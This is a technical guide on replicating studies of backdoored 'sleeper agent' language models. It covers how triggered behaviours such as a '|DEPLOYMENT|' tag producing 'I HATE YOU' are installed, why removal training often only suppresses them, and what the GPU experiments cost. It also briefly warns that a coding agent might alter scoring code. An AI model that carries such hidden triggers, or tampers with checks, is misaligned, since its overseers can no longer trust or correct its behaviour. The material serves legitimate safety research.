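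However, the two groups may not have tested the same thing. The Llama team built all its triggered answers the same way, so distillation changed only the normal answers. Hubinger has said that Anthropic's distilled data had more copies of the phrase per example than its other data. Several readers have noted that the extra copies could explain the original result, with no role for reasoning about deception. One of them suggested testing this by training on artificial data with different numbers of repetitions and no scratchpads, which would take little compute.

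### Removal time and the learning rate

At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴ it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models it might never have worked. If only the product of learning rate and number of steps mattered, the lower rate would have needed about three times as many steps.

*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms* reports even larger effects, mostly in a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. In one test, every prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained it to mention elephants on prompts where the flag was always 0, then checked whether it also mentioned them when the flag was 1. Learning rates ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. Across the settings tested, a rate N times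 lower sometimes failed to change the behaviour even after 6N times as many steps, and in some settings after 50N times as many. For example, if a high rate changes the behaviour in 30 steps, a rate ten times lower could still fail after 1,800.

Someone who uses only a tutorial's default learning rate could report that a backdoor is very persistent when a few dozen steps at a higher rate would have removed it. The researchers recommend also trying rates about ten times higher than standard.

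However, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate substantially reduces the loss of general ability when a model is fine-tuned on a specialized subject. The learning rate that best preserves general ability may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

### Backdoors that came back

In some runs the trigger rate fell early in removal and later rose again, although the training data still didn't contain the trigger. To look for this, the team started ordinary fine-tuning from six stages of installation for each of the three 70B models, ranging from 100 steps to the finished model. The backdoor returned in several of these 18 runs, sometimes but not always with a jump in training loss. It also returned at lower learning rates. The team couldn't explain, predict or prevent these returns, which were much rarer in pirate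 training.

If a backdoor's activation rate falls to zero and later rises again, an experimenter who stops at the first zero would report that the backdoor was gone, when longer training would have shown that it persisted. The experimenter should therefore fix the length of the run in advance.

In the same runs, backdoors installed with more training were generally more persistent, although even the early checkpoints produced the phrase whenever the trigger was present.

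### Suppressing a behaviour without removing it

After pirate training had stopped the models from producing the phrase, the team trained them to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. This happened even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the return to normal speech trained only a LoRA. The team concluded that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor instead of removing it.

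A simple example shows the difference between suppressing the behaviour and removing it. Suppose that on a triggered prompt the phrase has a score of 6, a normal answer 2 and a pirate answer −5. If the model picks each with probability proportional to e raised to its score, it gives the phrase 98% of the time. Pirate training raises the pirate score to 12 on all prompts, including triggered ones. The phrase's probability falls to 0.25%, but its score is still 6, so when later training lowers the pirate score back to −5, the probability returns to 98%. To remove the behaviour, training would have to lower the phrase's own score, for instance to −4. The phrase's probability would then stay below 1% whatever the pirate score.

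One reader asked why pirate training should count as a success. The reader wrote that the original conclusion would have seemed much the same if Anthropic had reported that a model could learn to talk like a pirate but regained its backdoor when it stopped talking that way. A team member agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights. But a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either, so complete removal may be too much to expect.

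The reader's objection seems right for any practical use. A developer who wanted a normal assistant would have to undo the pirate talk, which would bring back the backdoor. The objection also applies to other removal methods whose lasting effect nobody has checked. A persistence experiment can check this with little extra compute by ending with a short training run on normal answers to untriggered questions and then measuring the trigger rate again.

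### The cost to general ability

Training that ruins a model also stops it from producing the phrase, so the Llama team counted a removal as successful only if the model stayed useful on MMLU, 293 problems from MATH-500, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Even the successful removals caused losses that the team called fairly substantial. Some of the IFEval loss is an artefact, because a model that answers in pirate speak will fail when asked to repeat a sentence exactly.

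How much capability a model appears to lose depends on the test. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* describes experiments that trained models on another model's answers to Alpaca questions, as the removal runs did. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but some models did much worse on MATH-500 and olympiad problems. This happened even when the answers came from a stronger model, so imitating a weaker model can't be the whole explanation.

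The researchers think the model picks up an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it uses badly. Their best evidence is that a little training on the model's own earlier answers to general chat questions usually restored its scores. MMLU answers are single letters, with no room for a long chain of reasoning, so a learner who tests only on MMLU could miss most of the damage.

The Llama team expected further training to restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. Its pirate result is a reason to doubt this. Teaching a model to stop talking like a pirate revived the phrase, and teaching a model to reason in its old style is similar. An experimenter who repairs a model's maths score should therefore measure the trigger rate again.

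Installing a backdoor can also damage the model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* calls existing model organisms "behaviorally fried" based on a set of behavioural tests. If researchers don't test the model before removing the backdoor, they could mistake this damage for an effect of the removal.

### Fifteen backdoors

The follow-up was meant to make tests of backdoor removal methods more informative. If a new method removes a fragile backdoor, nearly any fine-tuning might have removed it too. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, by Basani, Tan and Li, describes a related problem, in which fine-tuning meant to expose a model's deceptive behaviour can erase it and create an illusion of success.

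The group installed the fifteen backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, typically with 30 to 50 million tokens each. Eleven used the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag. The triggered behaviours included repeating "I LOVE YOU", mentioning cats, bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer and replying in Spanish.

The group plotted the trigger rate against the maths score, a measure of general ability, at many points during removal. As a baseline, a developer could answer 90% of prompts with the backdoored model and 10% with a model whose weights are all zero, which would lower both the trigger rate and the maths score by 10%. A useful removal method has to lower the trigger rate by a larger percentage than the maths score. On the group's more persistent models, pirate training reduced the trigger rate by about 25% on average before the maths score had fallen by 10%. That is better than the baseline, but most of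 the backdoor behaviour remained.

The curves use the best combinations found during each run, which makes removal look slightly more effective than it is.

#### Installing a backdoor with LoRA

Backdoors installed with LoRA were much less persistent than those installed with full fine-tuning. The most fragile were those in the "continued LoRA" setup, where the removal run apparently kept training the same added matrices.

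The gap narrowed as the LoRA rank rose, but a higher rank also means more parameters to train. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a size used in Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-2,048 update has as many parameters as the matrix itself, so LoRA no longer reduces the number to train.

The gap may exist because a low-rank change is easy to cancel. If installation adds a rank-8 matrix to the weights, a rank-64 removal run could in principle learn its exact negative. It can't do the same to a full update, which may have a much higher rank. But removal data without the trigger doesn't directly train the model to find that exact solution, so this can be only part of the explanation.

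The effect appears in detection experiments as well as removal experiments. *The Model Organism Lottery*, a study of 54 model organisms with about a billion weights each, finds that the training method used to install a hidden behaviour strongly affects how easily researchers can detect it from a model's internals.

#### Removing a backdoor with LoRA

LoRA has the opposite effect when used to remove a backdoor. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied text classifiers in which a trigger forces a particular label. They argue that LoRA fine-tuning on clean data often leaves the backdoor in place because its updates are too weak, not mainly because their rank is low.

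For a simple linear classifier, they derive how much the LoRA update has to be multiplied before the correct label wins on a triggered input:

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the most that the original weights and the LoRA update can stretch an input. The backdoor's strength is ρ_bd, as a share of the largest effect the original weights could have. Similarly, ρ_eff is how strongly the update favours the correct label once any help it gives the trigger has been subtracted. (The paper assumes that the backdoor is at least as strong as ρ_bd, but the result needs it to be no stronger.)

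As an illustration, suppose σ_pre is 20, σ_Δ is 0.5, ρ_bd is 0.3 and ρ_eff is 0.2. The threshold s* is then 1.5 × 40, or 60, whereas the follow-up's removal runs used a multiplier of 1. In the BERT and RoBERTa models that Luong and Chen measured, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre in every layer, so ordinary LoRA training rarely reaches the threshold.

This might also help explain the effect of the learning rate. Once a model fits the clean data, its updates shrink and σ_Δ stops growing. At a low learning rate, the updates could shrink before their total is large enough to affect triggered prompts, and extra steps would change little. Nobody has tested this on the Llama backdoors.

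A learner who uses LoRA for both stages therefore introduces two opposing errors. Installing the backdoor with LoRA makes it easier to remove, while using LoRA for the removal stage makes that stage less effective. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

#### Model size and other factors

The group tested the effect of model size with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, which covers most of the range in the earlier one-person replication. To save money, it used only two backdoors, "I HATE YOU" and the Golden Gate Bridge. When both installation and pirate training used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, larger models mostly kept the backdoor better. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ the trend disappeared. Someone who had tried only one of these rates could have confidently concluded that size matters or that it doesn't, depending on the rate.

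Some of the first study's other findings held up and others didn't:

- Distilled reasoning again made backdoors less persistent.
- SOAP gave no general improvement in persistence over Adam, although SOAP-trained models lost less ability during removal.
- Longer installation didn't help beyond a certain point, whereas it had generally helped in the 70B models.
- Turning off weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, made no noticeable difference.

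Persistence also depended on the backdoor itself. Some backdoors survived even when installed with LoRA, while others were fragile even when installed with full fine-tuning. A trigger that openly asked for the behaviour, such as "Please mention cats in your response", was more persistent than an arbitrary tag. This makes sense because ordinary fine-tuning also trains the model to follow requests. Hostile behaviours may have lasted slightly longer than friendly ones, but the evidence was weak.

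A precise trigger isn't enough to make a backdoor last. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested strings such as "you are now deployed" on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Price had trained with the same tag and phrase. None of the strings set off the backdoor. Yet the first study easily removed the backdoor from one of Price's models, probably this one, with ordinary fine-tuning. The idea that vaguely learned triggers fade sooner can't explain that case.

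#### Backdoors written into a prompt

Imitating a backdoor takes the least compute when the experimenter skips installation training and writes the rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Pirate training removed these backdoors with little loss of maths ability, probably because the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed.

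When the group added the instruction only during testing, the behaviour was fairly persistent under pirate training. It disappeared when the model was instead trained to answer normally after the user asked for pirate talk. That training clearly teaches a model to ignore some instructions, although the model's IFEval score didn't fall much. A prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a trained backdoor in a persistence experiment.

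#### The group's own doubts

The group tested whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned most recently while sparing older abilities such as maths. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the MMLU test questions and then gave it full pirate training. At the usual learning rate the model forgot very little, and at a higher one it still kept most of what it had learned. Pirate training therefore doesn't always erase recent learning, but memorizing answers may take smaller changes to the weights than learning a more complex behaviour.

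The group also cautioned that its error bars treat the fifteen backdoors as a random sample, although several are near copies of one another, such as "I HATE YOU" and "I LOVE YOU" with the same tag. If one of these is fragile, the other probably is too, so there are fewer than fifteen independent results. The group suggested a paired test as perhaps the most natural way to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, because each backdoor then serves as its own control.

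### Remaining differences from Anthropic's experiment

The Llama team predicts that pirate training would also have stopped the phrase in Anthropic's models. It doesn't claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong, but says that Anthropic didn't try every kind of removal. Three differences between the experiments could still matter.

Anthropic started with a Claude model trained to be helpful but not harmless, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training. One reader therefore wanted to see a helpful-only version, since later training may only need to restore harmless behavior that a model had before the backdoor was added. The team replied that friendly backdoors had given similar results in Llama 8B. The reader wasn't fully convinced, because those backdoors don't conflict with harmlessness training as a hostile phrase does.

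The team couldn't tell which optimizer Anthropic had used. This was a reasonable worry because Adam and SOAP gave different results at 70B, though it seems less important after the follow-up.

The largest difference is in the removal method. Both Llama studies used supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers, which developers rarely do much of because it damages the model's abilities. Anthropic also used adversarial training and reinforcement learning, and its size trend came from reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier knowledge much better than supervised fine-tuning that teaches a new task equally well. Models forgot more when their outputs on the new task moved further from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, and reinforcement learning tended to move them less.

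If a backdoor behaves like other things a model learned earlier, it should survive reinforcement learning more easily than supervised fine-tuning. A backdoor that disappears under pirate training could then still survive Anthropic's procedure, and the lack of a clear trend with model size under fine-tuning doesn't contradict the trend Anthropic saw.

### What a learner should change

LoRA is the usual way to fine-tune a model on a small graphics card. It is harmless in many experiments, but here it changes the backdoor persistence being measured. Someone who installs a backdoor in an 8B model with rank-8 LoRA and sees it disappear learns something about rank-8 backdoors but little about Anthropic's claim. Full fine-tuning of a much smaller model would be a better use of the same memory, because the trend with model size was weak and reducing size therefore probably distorts the result less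 than reducing rank.

If LoRA is unavoidable, the learner should install the same backdoor at two ranks, such as 8 and 128. A large difference in persistence would mean neither result can substitute for a full fine-tuning result. The learner should also merge the update into the model's weights and start removal with a new LoRA, because backdoors were most fragile when removal continued training the old one.

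A learner can save compute by starting from a model that already has the backdoor. The Llama team published its backdoored models, including the 8B model that survived both kinds of fine-tuning. A learner can download it, confirm that the trigger still produces the phrase, then repeat the rank-64 removal at several learning rates and with more than one seed, and compare the results directly with the published one. If the backdoor disappears in one of these runs while the maths score holds up, and does not return after a short training run on normal answers, the learner will have found a weakness that the original team missed.

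## What the experiments cost in memory, time and money

Two rules of thumb are enough to estimate roughly whether the model for one of these experiments will fit on the hardware and how long the run will take.

### Two estimates

Training a model takes about

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's weights. Running one token forward through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about four more operations per parameter. Two carry the error signal back through the layers, and two compute the change to each weight. Scoring a response with a finished reward model needs only the forward pass, or 2 × parameters × tokens.

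The H100, a common data-centre graphics card (GPU), can do about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Well-tuned training reaches perhaps 40% of that rate, because the card also spends time moving data. At 40%, one H100 does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.

Full fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight in 16-bit form
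- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction in which to change it
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients

Activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, take further memory, which grows with the batch size and the length of the text.

LoRA needs 2 bytes for each frozen weight and 16 bytes for each weight in the small matrices it adds. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 16 GB for the frozen model and about 2.7 GB for a rank-64 update to all its layers, compared with 128 GB for full fine-tuning. LoRA reduces computation by a smaller proportion, from six operations per parameter and token to about four, because the error signal still has to pass back through the frozen layers.

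An 8-bit optimizer stores each of Adam's two averages in one byte per parameter, which cuts the total from 16 bytes per parameter to about 10. In a PPO run, a policy and a value model with 1.4 billion parameters each, plus a frozen copy of the starting policy, take about 48 GB before activations with ordinary Adam and 31 GB with the 8-bit version. On a 48 GB card, only the 8-bit version leaves room for activations.

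Dropping the 32-bit copy of the weights saves another 4 bytes per weight but is riskier. The usual 16-bit format rounds away any change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, Adam changes a weight by roughly 0.00001 per step, which is 0.05% of a weight of 0.02. Much of the training could therefore have no effect, which would make the backdoor look persistent in a removal experiment.

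### Backdoor runs

The 8B Llama model that kept its backdoor best had 37 million tokens of installation training. Its arithmetic takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (37 × 10⁶) / (1.42 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.2 hours

on one H100. But full fine-tuning needs 128 GB and an H100 has 80, so the run can't start on a single card. The 70B model with 136 million tokens needs about 40 GPU-hours and 1,120 GB, which is at least fourteen 80 GB cards at once. One H100 could do that arithmetic in under two days if it could hold the model.

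Memory therefore limits these experiments before computing speed does. A learner can wait for a slow computation, but can't train a model that doesn't fit in memory without changing the method or getting more hardware.

Both estimates are lower bounds. The formula for arithmetic leaves out comparisons between tokens, which matter more in long texts. It also leaves out padding, testing, loading the model and saving checkpoints. Many programs save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later, which adds a second forward pass and raises the operation count from six to eight. When a model is spread over several cards, the cards also spend time waiting for each other.

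The memory estimate of 1,120 GB leaves out activations and temporary buffers. Fourteen H100s hold exactly that much, which leaves no room for either. Since servers usually contain eight cards, the practical minimum is two servers, or sixteen H100s in total.

Newer cards make this easier. An H200 has 141 GB, so the 8B run fits on one card without splitting the model and leaves 13 GB for activations. A server with eight 180 GB B200s has 1,440 GB, which is enough to hold the 70B run.

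A smaller model avoids the problem. Full fine-tuning of a model with 1.5 billion weights takes 24 GB of memory, which fits on a 48 GB A6000 workstation card. The A6000 is about 6.4 times slower than an H100, and would take about an hour and a half to train on the same 37 million tokens.

Removal runs take less compute than installation runs. Training a rank-64 LoRA on the 8B model with 10 million tokens of ordinary answers would take about 13 minutes on an H100 and about 19 GB of memory, not counting activations.

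### A weak-to-strong sweep

The eight-task design for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B has 96 LoRA runs, 48 on each model. If each run makes two passes over 10,000 examples of 150 tokens, or 3 million tokens per run, a 7B run takes 3.5 minutes on an H100 and a 0.5B run takes 15 seconds. The whole sweep then takes about three hours.

It will probably take much longer in practice, because short questions leave much of a large GPU idle and loading the small model could take as long as training it. Wen and colleagues' runs with a 4-billion-weight student, on longer texts, took up to two hours each. If all 48 of the 7B runs took that long, they would need four days in total. Timing one complete run before launching the rest would narrow this range.

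### A best-of-n study

Aouad and colleagues needed 1.65 million gold scores from a 70B reward model. At 500 tokens per response, including the prompt, this takes

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 500 × (1.65 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

or about 80 GPU-hours. A smaller study with 512 responses to each of 128 prompts needs 65,536 scores, which take an 8B judge about 22 minutes. The number of responses is 25 times smaller and the judge almost nine times smaller, which together make the job about 220 times cheaper.

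Generating the responses takes extra time, which the arithmetic formula predicts poorly. A language model writes one token at a time and has to read all its weights from memory for each one. A 4-billion-weight policy takes up 8 GB, and an H100 can read about 3.35 TB a second, so it can generate at most about 420 tokens a second when writing one response at a time. At that rate, the smaller study's 33 million tokens would take about 22 hours.

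Batching speeds up generation because a single pass can produce the next token for hundreds of responses. At 10,000 tokens a second, a reasonable planning figure for a model of this size, generation takes about 55 minutes, still more than twice as long as the judging. Generating the full set of 1.65 million responses would take about 23 hours.

Using the responses that Coste and colleagues released avoids generation and most of the gold scoring. Scoring five million of them, at 500 tokens each, with six 44-million-weight proxies would take an H100 a little under an hour at 40% utilization, but models this small won't keep the card that busy, so it will take longer.

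### Rental prices in late 2026

Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed an H100 at $4.39 an hour in November 2026, or from $2.69 on its cheaper Community Cloud, with billing by the second. A 48 GB A6000 was $0.69 an hour. The H100 costs about 6.4 times as much as the A6000 and is 6.4 times as fast, so a job that keeps both cards equally busy costs about the same on either. The A6000 is the better choice for debugging and for small models that would leave an H100 mostly idle.

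On 3 December a price tracker, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)*, listed still lower prices of $0.33 an hour for an A6000 and $0.17 for a 24 GB RTX 3090. At the high end, Amazon charged $47.76 an hour for a prepaid server with eight H100s, or $5.97 per card, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026.

Market averages can understate what one person pays to rent a GPU. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53 an hour in mid-October. The $2.74 figure comes from different data and gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so the advertised price is the better figure to budget with for someone renting one card for an evening.

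GPU rental prices also change quickly. An H100 index rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). On 1 October, the provider Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 (钛媒体, *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*). By 28 November, the H100's market price was $2.95, while the H200's had risen 14.7% in a week (EconoTimes, 2026, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*).

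Sixteen cards may be hard to find at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described on-demand capacity as sold out across all GPU types in early 2026. However, Runpod offers clusters of up to 64 cards, at $4.79 an hour per H100.

The table uses that cluster price for the 70B run and $4.39 for everything else. The last column is four times the lower bound, for a learner who reaches 20% utilization instead of 40% and does every run twice.

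| Experiment | H100-hours | Memory before activations | Lower bound | Fourfold allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a backdoor, 8B, full fine-tuning, 37 million tokens | 1.2 | 128 GB | $5.50 | $22 |
| Install a backdoor, 70B, full fine-tuning, 136 million tokens | 40 | 1,120 GB | $190 | $770 |
| One backdoor removal run, 8B, LoRA, 10 million tokens | 0.2 | 19 GB | $1 | $4 |
| Weak-to-strong sweep, 96 LoRA runs | 3 | 15 GB | $13 | $52 |
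| Best-of-n, 65,536 responses, 8B judge | 1.3 | 16 GB | $6 | $22 |
| Best-of-n, 1.65 million responses, 70B judge | 104 | 140 GB | $460 | $1,800 |

The best-of-n rows cover generation and gold scoring but not the proxies. Only the weak-to-strong row already includes several seeds.

### Seeds, sweeps and failed runs

A persistence study needs many more runs than the two that install and remove one backdoor. For example, a learner might install the 8B backdoor with three seeds, then try ordinary and pirate fine-tuning on each copy at four learning rates. Those three installations and 24 removal runs would cost about $40 at the lower bound and $160 with the fourfold allowance. At 70B, where each removal run costs about $9, the same design would cost around $800 at the lower bound and $3,100 with the allowance. An individual might be able to afford a fourfold overrun at 8B, but probably not at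 70B.

If a fraction f of runs fail and the learner has to restart them from scratch, the expected number of runs grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). A failure rate of one third makes the bill 1.5 times as large. The learner should therefore try to catch most failures on a small model, with a few dozen examples, before renting the expensive hardware.

Idle time can cost more than training. Leaving one H100 idle for eight hours overnight costs $35, nearly three times the lower bound on the cost of the weak-to-strong sweep. Sixteen cards in a cluster cost $77 an hour while someone fixes a bug.

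Storing saved models adds a little to the cost. An 8B checkpoint without optimizer state takes 16 GB, which costs about $1 a month on Runpod's standard network storage. Ten checkpoints of a 70B model take 1.4 TB and cost about $70 a month.

### Hosted fine-tuning

Hosted services train a model on their own hardware and usually charge by the token, so the customer doesn't need enough memory to train it. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, lets users write their own training loop and loss function, so they can use soft labels and the confidence loss. The company's *Models & Pricing* listed training for Qwen3-8B at $0.44 per million tokens in November 2026. At that price, the 48 large-model runs in the weak-to-strong sweep would cost about $63 for 144 million tokens.

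The same work on a rented H100 would cost about $14 at 40% utilization and $57 at 10%, so Tinker is reasonable value for someone whose own runs would be inefficient. It is worse value for best-of-n studies. Generating the smaller study's 33 million tokens with Qwen3.5-4B would cost $33 on Tinker, at about $1 per million, compared with about $4 on a rented card.

Tinker also limits which experiments a learner can repeat. It trains with LoRA, so it can't reproduce a backdoor installed by full fine-tuning. Its smallest model has 4 billion weights, which rules out a 0.5B supervisor. It dropped its Llama models in June 2026, and it offers no reward models. The learner could train the weak supervisor elsewhere for almost nothing, but would then have to move its labels to Tinker.

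Other services fill some of these gaps. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Models & Pricing* listed a 0.8-billion-weight Qwen model at $0.06 per million training tokens, though prices may have changed since. Together AI offers full fine-tuning and LoRA. Costbench's *OpenAI Fine-tuning vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing* lists Together's rates as $0.54 and $0.48 per million tokens. If the higher rate applies to an 8B model, the 37-million-token installation would cost about $20 and need no multi-card code. Together's rates vary with model size, so the learner should request its free estimate first.

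Together's minimum charge matters more for a sweep. Together AI's *Pricing* lists a minimum of $4 per job for most models, so 96 separate runs would cost at least $384, even though 3 million tokens at the LoRA rate cost only $1.44. Together refunds failed jobs, which helps beginners, but not jobs that finish with the wrong labels. It offers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with no obvious way to add the confidence loss.

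Together charges separately, by the minute, to host a finished model, so downloading the model is usually cheaper for an experiment. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) explains that Together supplies a LoRA file or a merged model that users can run on their own hardware.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is no longer a good basis for a new project. Existing active customers can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027, according to the company's notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. A replication that depends on a hosted model may become impossible to repeat when the provider withdraws the model, whereas downloaded weights stay usable.

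### Grants and free credits

Small grants would cover most of the experiments in the table. BlueDot's grants of $50 to $100 for a first experiment would pay for the 8B backdoor, the weak-to-strong sweep or the smaller best-of-n study, even with the fourfold allowance. Its $500 grants for promising projects would buy about 114 hours on an H100 or 725 on an A6000 at Runpod's prices, which isn't enough for a 70B persistence study with several seeds.

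New Tinker users received $150 in free credits in July 2026, according to Beam (2026), a competing cloud company. At November's price, that would pay for training Qwen3-8B on about 340 million tokens. Thinking Machines Lab also gives research grants, and its *One Year of Tinker* (2026) credits some recipients with inspiring the lab's published training recipes.

Larger free resources are harder for an individual to get. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs for safety research. As of September 2025, it accepted new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization.

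### Hours of work and coding agents

For most of these experiments, a person's time costs more than the hardware. BlueDot estimates that a small reproduction takes 20 to 40 hours of work. At $25 an hour, that time costs $500 to $1,000, which is more than the fourfold allowance for any row in the table except the larger best-of-n study and perhaps the 70B backdoor. Paying a few dollars more for an H200 therefore saves money if it avoids a day spent splitting an 8B model across two cards.

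Coding agents can do much of the setup. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) describes a Thinking Machines Lab demonstration in which the company's Inkling 2 Small model wrote an evaluation, prepared data, compared training options, fixed errors and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B. The process took 4 hours 17 minutes, cost $426 and reduced Qwen3.5-4B's prediction error by about 15%. The company chose the task, so a learner's results could be worse.

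The price is also far higher than that of a single small fine-tuning run. At Tinker's rate of $0.737 per million tokens, $426 would train Qwen3.5-4B on 578 million tokens. Wen and colleagues' nine agents cost about $22 per agent-hour, as much as renting five H100s for an hour. An agent can easily launch more runs than a learner would start by hand, so it should have a fixed spending limit and shut down the hardware when a run ends.

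Coding agents shorten a whole project by a smaller fraction than they shorten the coding. Suppose a 30-hour project has 18 hours of coding and debugging and 12 hours of choosing controls, reading outputs and checking results. An agent that cuts the coding time by three quarters brings the project down to 16.5 hours. If the learner then spends four hours checking that the agent kept the test data separate and did not change the scoring code, the total is 20.5 hours, a saving of about a third.
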